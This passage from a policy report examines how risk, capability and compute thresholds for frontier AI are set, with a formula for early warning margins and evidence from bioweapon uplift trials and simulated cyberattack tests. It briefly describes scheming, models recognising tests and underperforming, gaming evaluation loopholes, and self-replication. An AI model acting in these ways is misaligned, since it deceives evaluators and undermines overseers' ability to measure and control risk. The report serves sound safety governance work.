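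AI developers lack most of the data needed to set such limits. An aviation regulator knows how many hours aircraft fly and has records of how their parts fail. AI has few past incidents to count, and the models change quickly. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant knowledge is also divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

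Experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power debated the comparison at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the OECD blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Some argued that frontier AI is too new and too general for similar limits. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The history partly supports the second group. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues take as a model, estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by dividing it into smaller events and giving each a probability, so engineers did not have to wait for a long record of disasters. But attackers, unlike faulty valves, look for ways around safety systems, so the probabilities in an AI risk model are harder to estimate and may change once attackers learn of the safeguards.

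The participants also found it difficult to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sees this as a reason to rely on capability for now. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise", more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum agrees with Koessler and colleagues that risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly if estimates improve. However, unlike them, it does not urge companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, and its own members would be bound by the results.

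The Forum also describes a fourth type, outcome-based thresholds, which Meta had adopted. The developer names an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that could lead to it, then tests whether its model could "uniquely" enable one of them. This approach focuses on the harm, but the result then depends on what else is available. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same scenario, the new model no longer does so uniquely.

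Companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because nobody has tied them to a specific likelihood of harm. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit link between this definition and the company's capability thresholds.

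### From a risk limit to a capability limit

The link between the two depends on a simple relation:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a government will tolerate an added yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a mass-casualty biological attack. Because the limit concerns one kind of attack, harm per success stays fixed, and only the number of attempts and their chance of success matter. Without AI, there are two attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Splitting the permitted increase between the two attempts allows an extra 5 in 100,000 for each, so the chance of success per attempt may rise from 1 to 6 in 100,000, a sixfold uplift.

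With 20 attempts a year, each attempt's share of the increase is only 0.5 in 100,000. The chance of success may then rise to no more than 1.5 in 100,000, a 1.5-fold uplift. In general, for probabilities this small:

permitted uplift = 1 + (permitted added yearly chance ÷ baseline yearly chance)

The baseline yearly chance is the number of attempts multiplied by each attempt's chance of success without AI. A model that triples the chance of success would be acceptable with two attempts a year and unacceptable with 20. The capability limit therefore depends on the number of attempts, which cannot be measured by testing the model. An intelligence agency might be able to estimate it, but a company would struggle to do so alone.

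The model may also increase the number of attempts, because people who would never have tried may come to believe they could succeed. If attempts doubled from two to four while the chance of success rose to 6 in 100,000, the yearly chance of an attack would go from 2 to 24 in 100,000. That increase is more than twice the limit, although the uplift per attempt is still the maximum from the first calculation. For this reason, the models of cyber risk that Jackson and colleagues describe estimate the number of attackers and the attacks per attacker separately.

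The relation also gives regulators a reason to measure uplift as a difference rather than a ratio, because expected harm depends on the difference. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to state increases in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the earlier example of a novice and a specialist designing a weapon, the specialist's chance rose by far more in absolute terms. Novices would therefore add more to the total risk only if they made about a thousand times as many attempts.

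Testers can't directly observe a chance as small as 6 in 100,000, because they would need many thousands of attempts to see even one success. Risk modellers instead divide an attack into stages, such as planning the attack and then obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. If each of these five stages had a 10% chance of success, the whole attack would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. An AI model could produce the sixfold uplift by raising one stage from 10% to 60%, or by raising all five to a little over 14%. Testers who looked only for a large improvement at one stage would miss small improvements across all five. Multiplying the chances also assumes that the stages are independent, but a group that succeeds at one stage is probably skilled enough to do well at the next. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this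 is rarely justified.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is compared with its predecessor, risk can build up unnoticed. Ten successive models that each add 0.9 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack would each stay within the invented limit, but together they would add 9 in 10,000. Comparing every model with a world before general-purpose AI would avoid this, but Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt AI.

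### Why laws still use compute

Compute is a less direct measure of harm than risk or capability, but it is the easiest to count. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so a developer would need about a thousand of them for a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that a developer can estimate the total before training, and that a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. It adds that the threshold is hard to evade, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

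However, the methods change. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, so the models just below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or improve a finished model with further training and tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the critic Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold.

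Computation spent when people use a model is a bigger problem. Many models now give better answers if they reason at length or make many attempts at a problem, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute thresholds in the EU, the UK and a since-revoked American order count only training. A model below the threshold might therefore match one above it if its users pay for enough computation, although *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that older models may stop improving long before their users run out of computation. Regulators cannot simply add this computation to the training total, because the same model would then be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, and nobody would know which before release.

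A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computation becomes cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. If regulators raise the threshold to limit their workload, they miss more of the efficient models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommend using compute to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This would keep the number of covered models steady, but a developer's obligations would depend on what its competitors train.

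Laws continue to use compute mainly because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before it has any test results. A capability evaluation needs a trained model, and the number of users is known only after release. Training a frontier model also costs millions of dollars, so a compute threshold spares universities and small companies, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Some errors are acceptable in a filter, since a harmless model above the threshold only has to go through a round of tests. But a dangerous model below it may escape examination altogether, so Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures, such as capability evaluations, as compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

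Some proposals for international treaties would use a compute threshold as a ban rather than a filter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation. Their ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors could check such a ban without agreeing on what a model can do, which matters when states distrust each other. But errors would be much more serious than with a filter, because a developer could not clear a harmless model by testing it.

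## How an early warning threshold is set below a red line

A red line usually describes something that nobody has yet seen an AI system do, such as keeping a copy of itself running on computers it has taken over. Testers cannot directly measure how close a model is to such an event, so they describe the harmful scenario, find the steps at which an attacker or an AI system now fails, and choose tests of those steps that today's models can attempt. Someone must then set the score that triggers the warning and decide what must happen when a model reaches it. The score is the least settled part, and in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

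### From a harmful scenario to a score

A useful scenario includes where the system operates, who or what causes the harm, and which ability makes the harm possible. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, calls these the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For the Beijing red line on replication, the environment might be a company's cloud account that an AI agent can access. The threat source would be the agent itself, acting without instructions, and the enabling capability would be the ability to move its weights, its program code and everything else it needs to another machine and run there. These details affect what has to be tested, because an agent that has the account's password only needs to copy files, while one without it must first earn or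 steal the money for a server.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has divided replication into steps in a benchmark called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five top-performing models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. A test of raising money would therefore be a poor measure of how close a model is to replicating, and a warning threshold is more useful at the later steps. In version 1.5 of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in hacking exercises where a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Models quickly solved easy and medium exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex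 reverse engineering, and they typically could not correct themselves after an error.

When the concern is misuse, the step that fails is often one a person performs, so the test should show whether a model gets that person past it. Testers can't let novices try to grow a dangerous pathogen, so they use safer substitute tasks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI does this. One of the framework's biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the prescribed tests include the benchmarks WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Both consist of multiple-choice questions, which cover knowledge better than laboratory work, since a novice who has all the right answers may still ruin a cell culture. Shanghai AI Lab's own troubleshooting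 test, in which a model must find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol, is closer to the difficulty a novice would face.

The laboratory tested models for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge and also measured how often they refused to answer. For an early warning threshold, testers would do better to report refusals separately. Otherwise, a developer could stay below the threshold by training the model to refuse while its knowledge keeps growing.

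The score needs to be specified in as much detail as the task, including the tools the model may use, the budget and the number of attempts. If a model completes a replication test in one attempt out of ten, and can try 20 times without its failures being noticed, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A threshold set at success in more than half of attempts would then trigger much too late. AISI cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try spontaneously. This matters less for a warning than for a red line, since a warning has to come before there is proof that the model can replicate.

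Finally, crossing the threshold needs to trigger a response. Koessler and colleagues suggest notices and further tests for risk thresholds, and these would work for capability thresholds too. They add that a regulator might have the power to veto a release, and that several thresholds at rising levels could let the response grow with the danger. The developer needs time to carry out any response, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that severe biological and cyber risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before deployment.

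### Precursory capabilities

The steps at which models now fail can also serve as thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies replace their loosely worded capability thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities. These are smaller skills without which a dangerous action would be impossible, so Pistillo calls them "but for" skills. He works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and his main example is scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. A model could hardly hide its abilities during tests, for instance, if it could not tell a test from ordinary use.

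Tests of component skills can give warning when tests of the dangerous capability itself do not. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance at each. At 50% per step, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, at 80% in 11% of attempts, and at 90% in 35%. Testers who tried only the whole task would see a long run of failures and then a sudden success, while testers who scored each step would see steady improvement. Pistillo accordingly suggests that the list could also help with forecasting.

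A missing precursor is stronger evidence than a present one, because a model that lacks a truly necessary skill cannot have the dangerous capability, while a model that has the skill may still lack several others. Some necessary skills are useless as warnings because models acquired them years ago. Reading, for example, is necessary for almost every misuse of a language model. Pistillo therefore arranges precursors on a spectrum by how close they are to the dangerous capability, and describes them as possible "penultimate redlines". The most informative precursors are probably those that models acquire last.

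It can be hard to show that a skill is necessary, because a person, a tool or another model may supply what the tested model lacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) discusses developers who filter dangerous material out of the training data. The resulting model can still use that material if someone provides it through a search tool. Testing the model alone would show that the precursor is missing, which would be falsely reassuring. Testers therefore have to give the model whatever help an attacker could give it.

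Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on the list, so that companies test for the same skills and outsiders can check the results. He notes the objection that this would take too long, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually needs about three years to develop a standard, and experts may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe. The delay is a serious concern, since an ability that doubled every four months would grow about 500-fold in three years. Pistillo proposes starting with the skills on which experts already agree, having the Frontier Model Forum publish a first list, and leaving ISO or a national body to complete it. AISI already tracks precursors, which it defines as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities, in its tests of autonomy.

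### Yellow lines and the Shanghai zones

Chinese researchers often call early warning thresholds yellow lines, the term Zhou Bowen used in 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as an extension of responsible scaling policies such as Anthropic's. It treats models on either side of the line much as the Venice statement does.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI built their 2025 framework on this idea, using the two lines to separate three zones. A developer may deploy a green-zone model routinely, with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen far enough.

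However, the two lines are not always on the same scale. Shanghai AI Lab describes red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. A developer cannot measure the distance between a scenario and an outcome as it could between two scores on one test. The framework therefore defines when a developer should become more careful, but gives little guidance on how early that point should come.

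None of the 18 models the laboratory tested crossed a red line. The models were available by July 2025 and came from developers including Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Risk | Placement of the tested models |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
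| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The biological and chemical entry differs from the rest because the testers were unable to show that most models were safe enough for the green zone, whereas for persuasion they saw models shift people's opinions. They said they would need detailed threat modelling to claim more about biology and chemistry. They didn't assign collusion a zone because it depends on how several agents interact, which can't be determined from a single model's capability.

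The placements also show that, for some models, the warning came too late for the developer to act on it. Thirteen of the 18 models had openly published weights, and since most of the 18 were in the yellow zone for persuasion, several of the models in that zone must have been open. A developer cannot put a model under controlled deployment once anyone has been able to download it.

Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models for version 1.5 in early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added harder cyberattack environments and a replication test in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. They reported that recent reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. But their summary table no longer assigns zones, so it is hard to tell whether models have moved closer to the red lines since 2025.

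### How large the safety margin has to be

Google DeepMind's policy comes closer to defining how far the warning threshold should be below the red line. Its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company's promise to run "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The alert "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". The threshold therefore has to be low enough that a model that stays below it in one evaluation will not reach the CCL before the next.

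Besides growth between tests, the safety margin has to allow for two other possibilities. The model or its successors may keep improving while safeguards are being installed after the alarm, and the test may have underestimated the model from the start. The formula below, which is original to this report, combines all three.

Take the worst case. A model scores just below the warning level, so nothing happens until the next test. That test raises the alarm, and the developer starts to install safeguards. Throughout, the model's full ability is higher than its measured ability by a constant factor, the elicitation gap. For the safeguards to be ready in time, full ability must not pass the red line before the installation ends. If ability doubles at a steady rate, this gives:

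warning level = red line ÷ (elicitation gap × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*))

Here *t* is the time between tests plus the time needed to install safeguards, and *d* is the time in which ability doubles.

A convenient measure of a model's ability for this example is the length of task it can complete. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Suppose a government sets a red line at 40-hour tasks, about a working week. Developers test every three months and need another three to install safeguards, and a model's full ability is 1.5 times what the tests show. These figures are invented, but the doubling times are published estimates.

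| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | about 15 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 9.4 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 6.4 hours |

Liu and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate of a doubling time of about seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, but that figure predates a correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%.

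If ability doubles every seven months, a model that scores just under 15 hours, with a full ability of about 22 hours, will score almost 20 hours three months later and trigger the warning. Its full ability will then be close to 30 hours, and it will reach 40 hours after another three months, just as the safeguards are ready. If ability instead doubled every four months, a regulator who had planned for seven would have set the warning threshold more than five hours too high.

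Developers can narrow the margin by acting faster. With a four-month doubling time, monthly tests would raise the warning level from 9.4 to 13.3 hours. Preparing safeguards before the warning, so that they only need to be switched on, would raise it to about 16 hours. A developer who stops training and deployment until the safeguards are in place gets the same benefit, since its own model does not improve during the pause. Without a credible promise to pause, the warning has to come earlier, which is a reason for regulators to treat such a promise as part of the threshold.

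A warning level should also lie within the range the test can measure reliably, even if the formula would allow a higher one. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model measured had already reached that range (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Testers could therefore have detected all three warning levels in the example, but they could not say with confidence whether a model had crossed the red line.

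Models with openly published weights need a wider margin. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) wrote a companion framework to the second version of the Shanghai framework (Tse et al.). They keep its red and yellow lines but hold that an open model crosses a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The relevant capability is what a well-resourced group could get the published model to do by training it further, and that group could then share its modified version with people who have no skill.

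This makes the elicitation gap in the formula larger. If outsiders could raise an open model's ability threefold rather than 1.5-fold, the warning level at a four-month doubling time would fall from 9.4 to 4.7 hours. The threefold figure is also invented. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They would have developers consider society's resilience when setting it, so better defences could justify a higher threshold. They recommend staged release for yellow-zone models and cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI released it first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete.

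### When to test again

The first company policies tied retesting to growth in effective compute, which is the computation used for training, adjusted for better methods. A new technique that achieves the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

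A rule of this kind has an advantage over a fixed schedule, because a company that scales up faster also has to test sooner. But it works only while training compute drives most of the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Effective compute is also hard for outsiders to check, because the company itself estimates the adjustment for better methods.

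Both companies have since moved away from these rules. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around published Risk Reports and safety roadmaps. DeepMind later promised to test its most powerful models "regularly". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment.

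A longer interval between tests requires a lower threshold. In the example with a four-month doubling time, lengthening the interval from three months to six lowers the warning level from 9.4 to 5.6 hours. An indefinite interval is worse because outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is low enough. DeepMind defines its alert threshold by what might happen before the next test, which outsiders cannot judge without knowing when that test will be.

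Tse and colleagues propose that a developer repeat the affected tests whenever it makes a material change to the training data, the methods used after initial training, the model's architecture, its tools and abilities as an agent, or the way it is released. This covers improvements that effective compute would miss, although the developer still decides which changes are material. Testing both after every material change and at a fixed maximum interval seems safest.

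### False alarms and misses

Because a lower warning level also catches more harmless models, a regulator has to weigh false alarms against misses. If the regulator can compare their costs, a standard result from decision theory gives the point at which to act:

raise the alarm if the probability that the model is dangerous > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

*F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. If *M* is 99 times *F*, the regulator should act when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If the harm is only as bad as the delay a false alarm causes, the probability would have to exceed 50%.

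The case for early warning thresholds is stronger for some risks than for others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group of mainly Chinese companies and institutes with some foreign experts, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for risks whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. For harms that occur often and spread quickly, it prioritizes prompt response and containment. A low threshold for biological weapons is therefore easier to justify than an equally low one for online fraud, where a government can learn from the early cases.

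If models repeatedly cross a threshold and no harm follows, the company can argue for raising it, an effect of false alarms that the formula leaves out. The argument may be wrong, because the warnings may have prevented harm by prompting better safeguards. But a regulator would find this hard to prove, and each unexplained false alarm makes the next warning less persuasive.

A test can show that a model has a capability, since a model that completes a task is clearly able to do it. Showing that the capability is absent is harder, because a poor score may only reflect weak elicitation. A company could promise to act once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, or to act unless tests rule it out. When results are inconclusive, only the second promise requires the company to act. Under the assumptions above, a probability of about 1% is enough to justify acting, so only the second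 promise makes sense. The Venice definition also supports the second promise, since IDAIS set the threshold where a model "may" cross a red line.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Pistillo proposes writing this standard into company policies. In his sample wording, a company takes protective measures as soon as a model is "plausibly capable" of a precursory skill and the company cannot show through a safety case that the system is safe.

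To rule out a capability, testers need something close to an upper limit on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which testers enter prompts and read the answers, only give a lower limit on how badly the model could behave. Testers get a better estimate of the upper limit if they tamper with the model as an attacker would, by training it on harmful material or altering its weights. The result still depends on the testers' skill and budget, and a more patient attacker may get further, which is another reason to include an elicitation gap in the margin.

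Models can also distort their own test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model holds back because it recognises a test, its score will be too low and testers may miss a danger. Finding a shortcut to the answer inflates the score and sets off a false alarm. Testers can usually discover a shortcut by reading the model's work, but convincing underperformance is much harder to detect.

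### Abilities that jump past the warning

Critics of early warning also doubt that models will pass through the warning range. Pistillo records the view that capabilities emerge too fast for anyone to list their components in advance. At a four-month doubling time, the formula's margin allows for a 2.8-fold increase over six months, but a single new model could bring that whole increase at once. A developer whose last model was just below the warning level would then find the next one already at the red line.

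Testing before release would still reveal this, but too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as self-replication or theft of the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Shanghai framework addresses this by calling for developers to predict capabilities before development begins, using scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how performance improves with computation. A prediction could provide a warning before the model exists. However, scaling laws describe overall performance better than the particular skills that red lines concern.

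The ten-step example suggests that some jumps come from how testers measure, and that scoring the component skills would reveal them in advance. This is less likely to help when one change improves every step together, as a new training method might, or when a new tool supplies the only missing skill. Behaviour can change even more abruptly than ability. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of the data used for further training was flawed. Measures of effective compute would not have registered such a small change, and the trend in earlier scores would not have predicted the dishonesty.

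A regulator who expects jumps can allow for them by replacing steady growth in the formula with the largest increase that one model might show over the previous one. If that increase were fivefold, and the developer paused while it installed safeguards, the warning threshold for a 40-hour red line would be 5.3 hours. Today's best models are well above that, so they would all have crossed the threshold already. It would no longer separate models that need a safety case from those that do not, and the regulator might as well require a safety case from every frontier developer.

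## What tests have shown about models near the thresholds

Since 2025, several AI companies have treated models as having reached one of their capability thresholds. In biology, they did so because their tests could no longer rule it out, although nobody had shown a novice making a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, since testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets.

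### Biology: safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could give such help. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July, although the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google also strengthened its precautions that year, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

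Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a planning trial that was one of the tests of the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

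Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The measured uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. But Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the dangerous capability, which was reasonable with so few participants. If the ± figures describe the spread among individuals and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.8 and 3.6.

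Other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. Anthropic let the model attempt each of two long virology tasks several times. Anthropic took a score above 80% as a sign of the dangerous capability and a score below 50% as grounds for ruling that capability out. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

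*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) questioned whether these evaluations measure an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants to test whether its models helped people plan one.

### Uplift on paper and in the laboratory

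Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, against a higher threshold, which concerns help to people who are already skilled. Experts with PhD-level training had to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. In the system card, Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.97 times over an internet-only group, compared with 1.82 times for Opus 4 in an earlier trial. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above two times would be an important signal, as would an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol, out of a possible 18. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8 critical failures.

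The text gives no confidence interval for either ratio, so these figures are less precise than they look. Average scores were 0.668 with Opus 4.5 and 0.498 with Opus 4, which implies control scores of about 0.34 and 0.27. If the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial had scored just half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have reached two times.

Participants also had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time helped the control group as well. The difference between the results with and without the model grew by almost half, from about 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose by only 8%. The difference matters more for expected harm.

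Both trials tested written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices do the laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone through harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

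Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and at least as many of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

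The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%.

AI helped novices much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 participants written, multiple-choice and programming problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes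 per question. Models working alone often scored even higher, which means many participants were not using them as well as they could have.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only by doing laboratory work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, which is that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, whereas a 2026 model got both right. If wrong advice held the novices back, the trial probably understates what people could do with newer models. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

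### How a model can be over a threshold without a clear effect

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 is compatible with the laboratory trial because Anthropic asked whether it could rule out significant help, while Hong and colleagues asked whether they could demonstrate any. If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a trial of this size will usually fail to detect the effect, and will also fail to show that it is negligible.

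The result can still constrain a risk estimate. In the earlier invented example, a government could accept a 1.5-fold uplift if there were 20 attempted attacks a year and a sixfold uplift if there were two. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.3-fold uplift across all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. As far as harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones, mid-2025 models were probably within the sixfold limit but may have exceeded the 1.5-fold one.

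According to a review published by MCNAIR, Anthropic now treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. The dispute is now about the higher threshold, where a model could stand in for expert researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has reworded this threshold and holds that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without reaching it. The MCNAIR reviewers called for new tests designed with third parties, larger human trials and independent risk assessments. The newest automated test they knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026.

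### Cyberattacks on a simulated network

The UK's AISI tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. Every run begins from the same point of entry, and the network has no active defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) describes the test as the best public proxy for a model's ability to carry out long attacks alone, though not a direct estimate of success against real targets.

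*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) compared seven models on this network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Later that month, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in two of ten attempts.

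Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but not how often it would. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, because a model with that rate would fail every time in about 2.5% of such tests:

(1 − 0.31)¹⁰ ≈ 0.025

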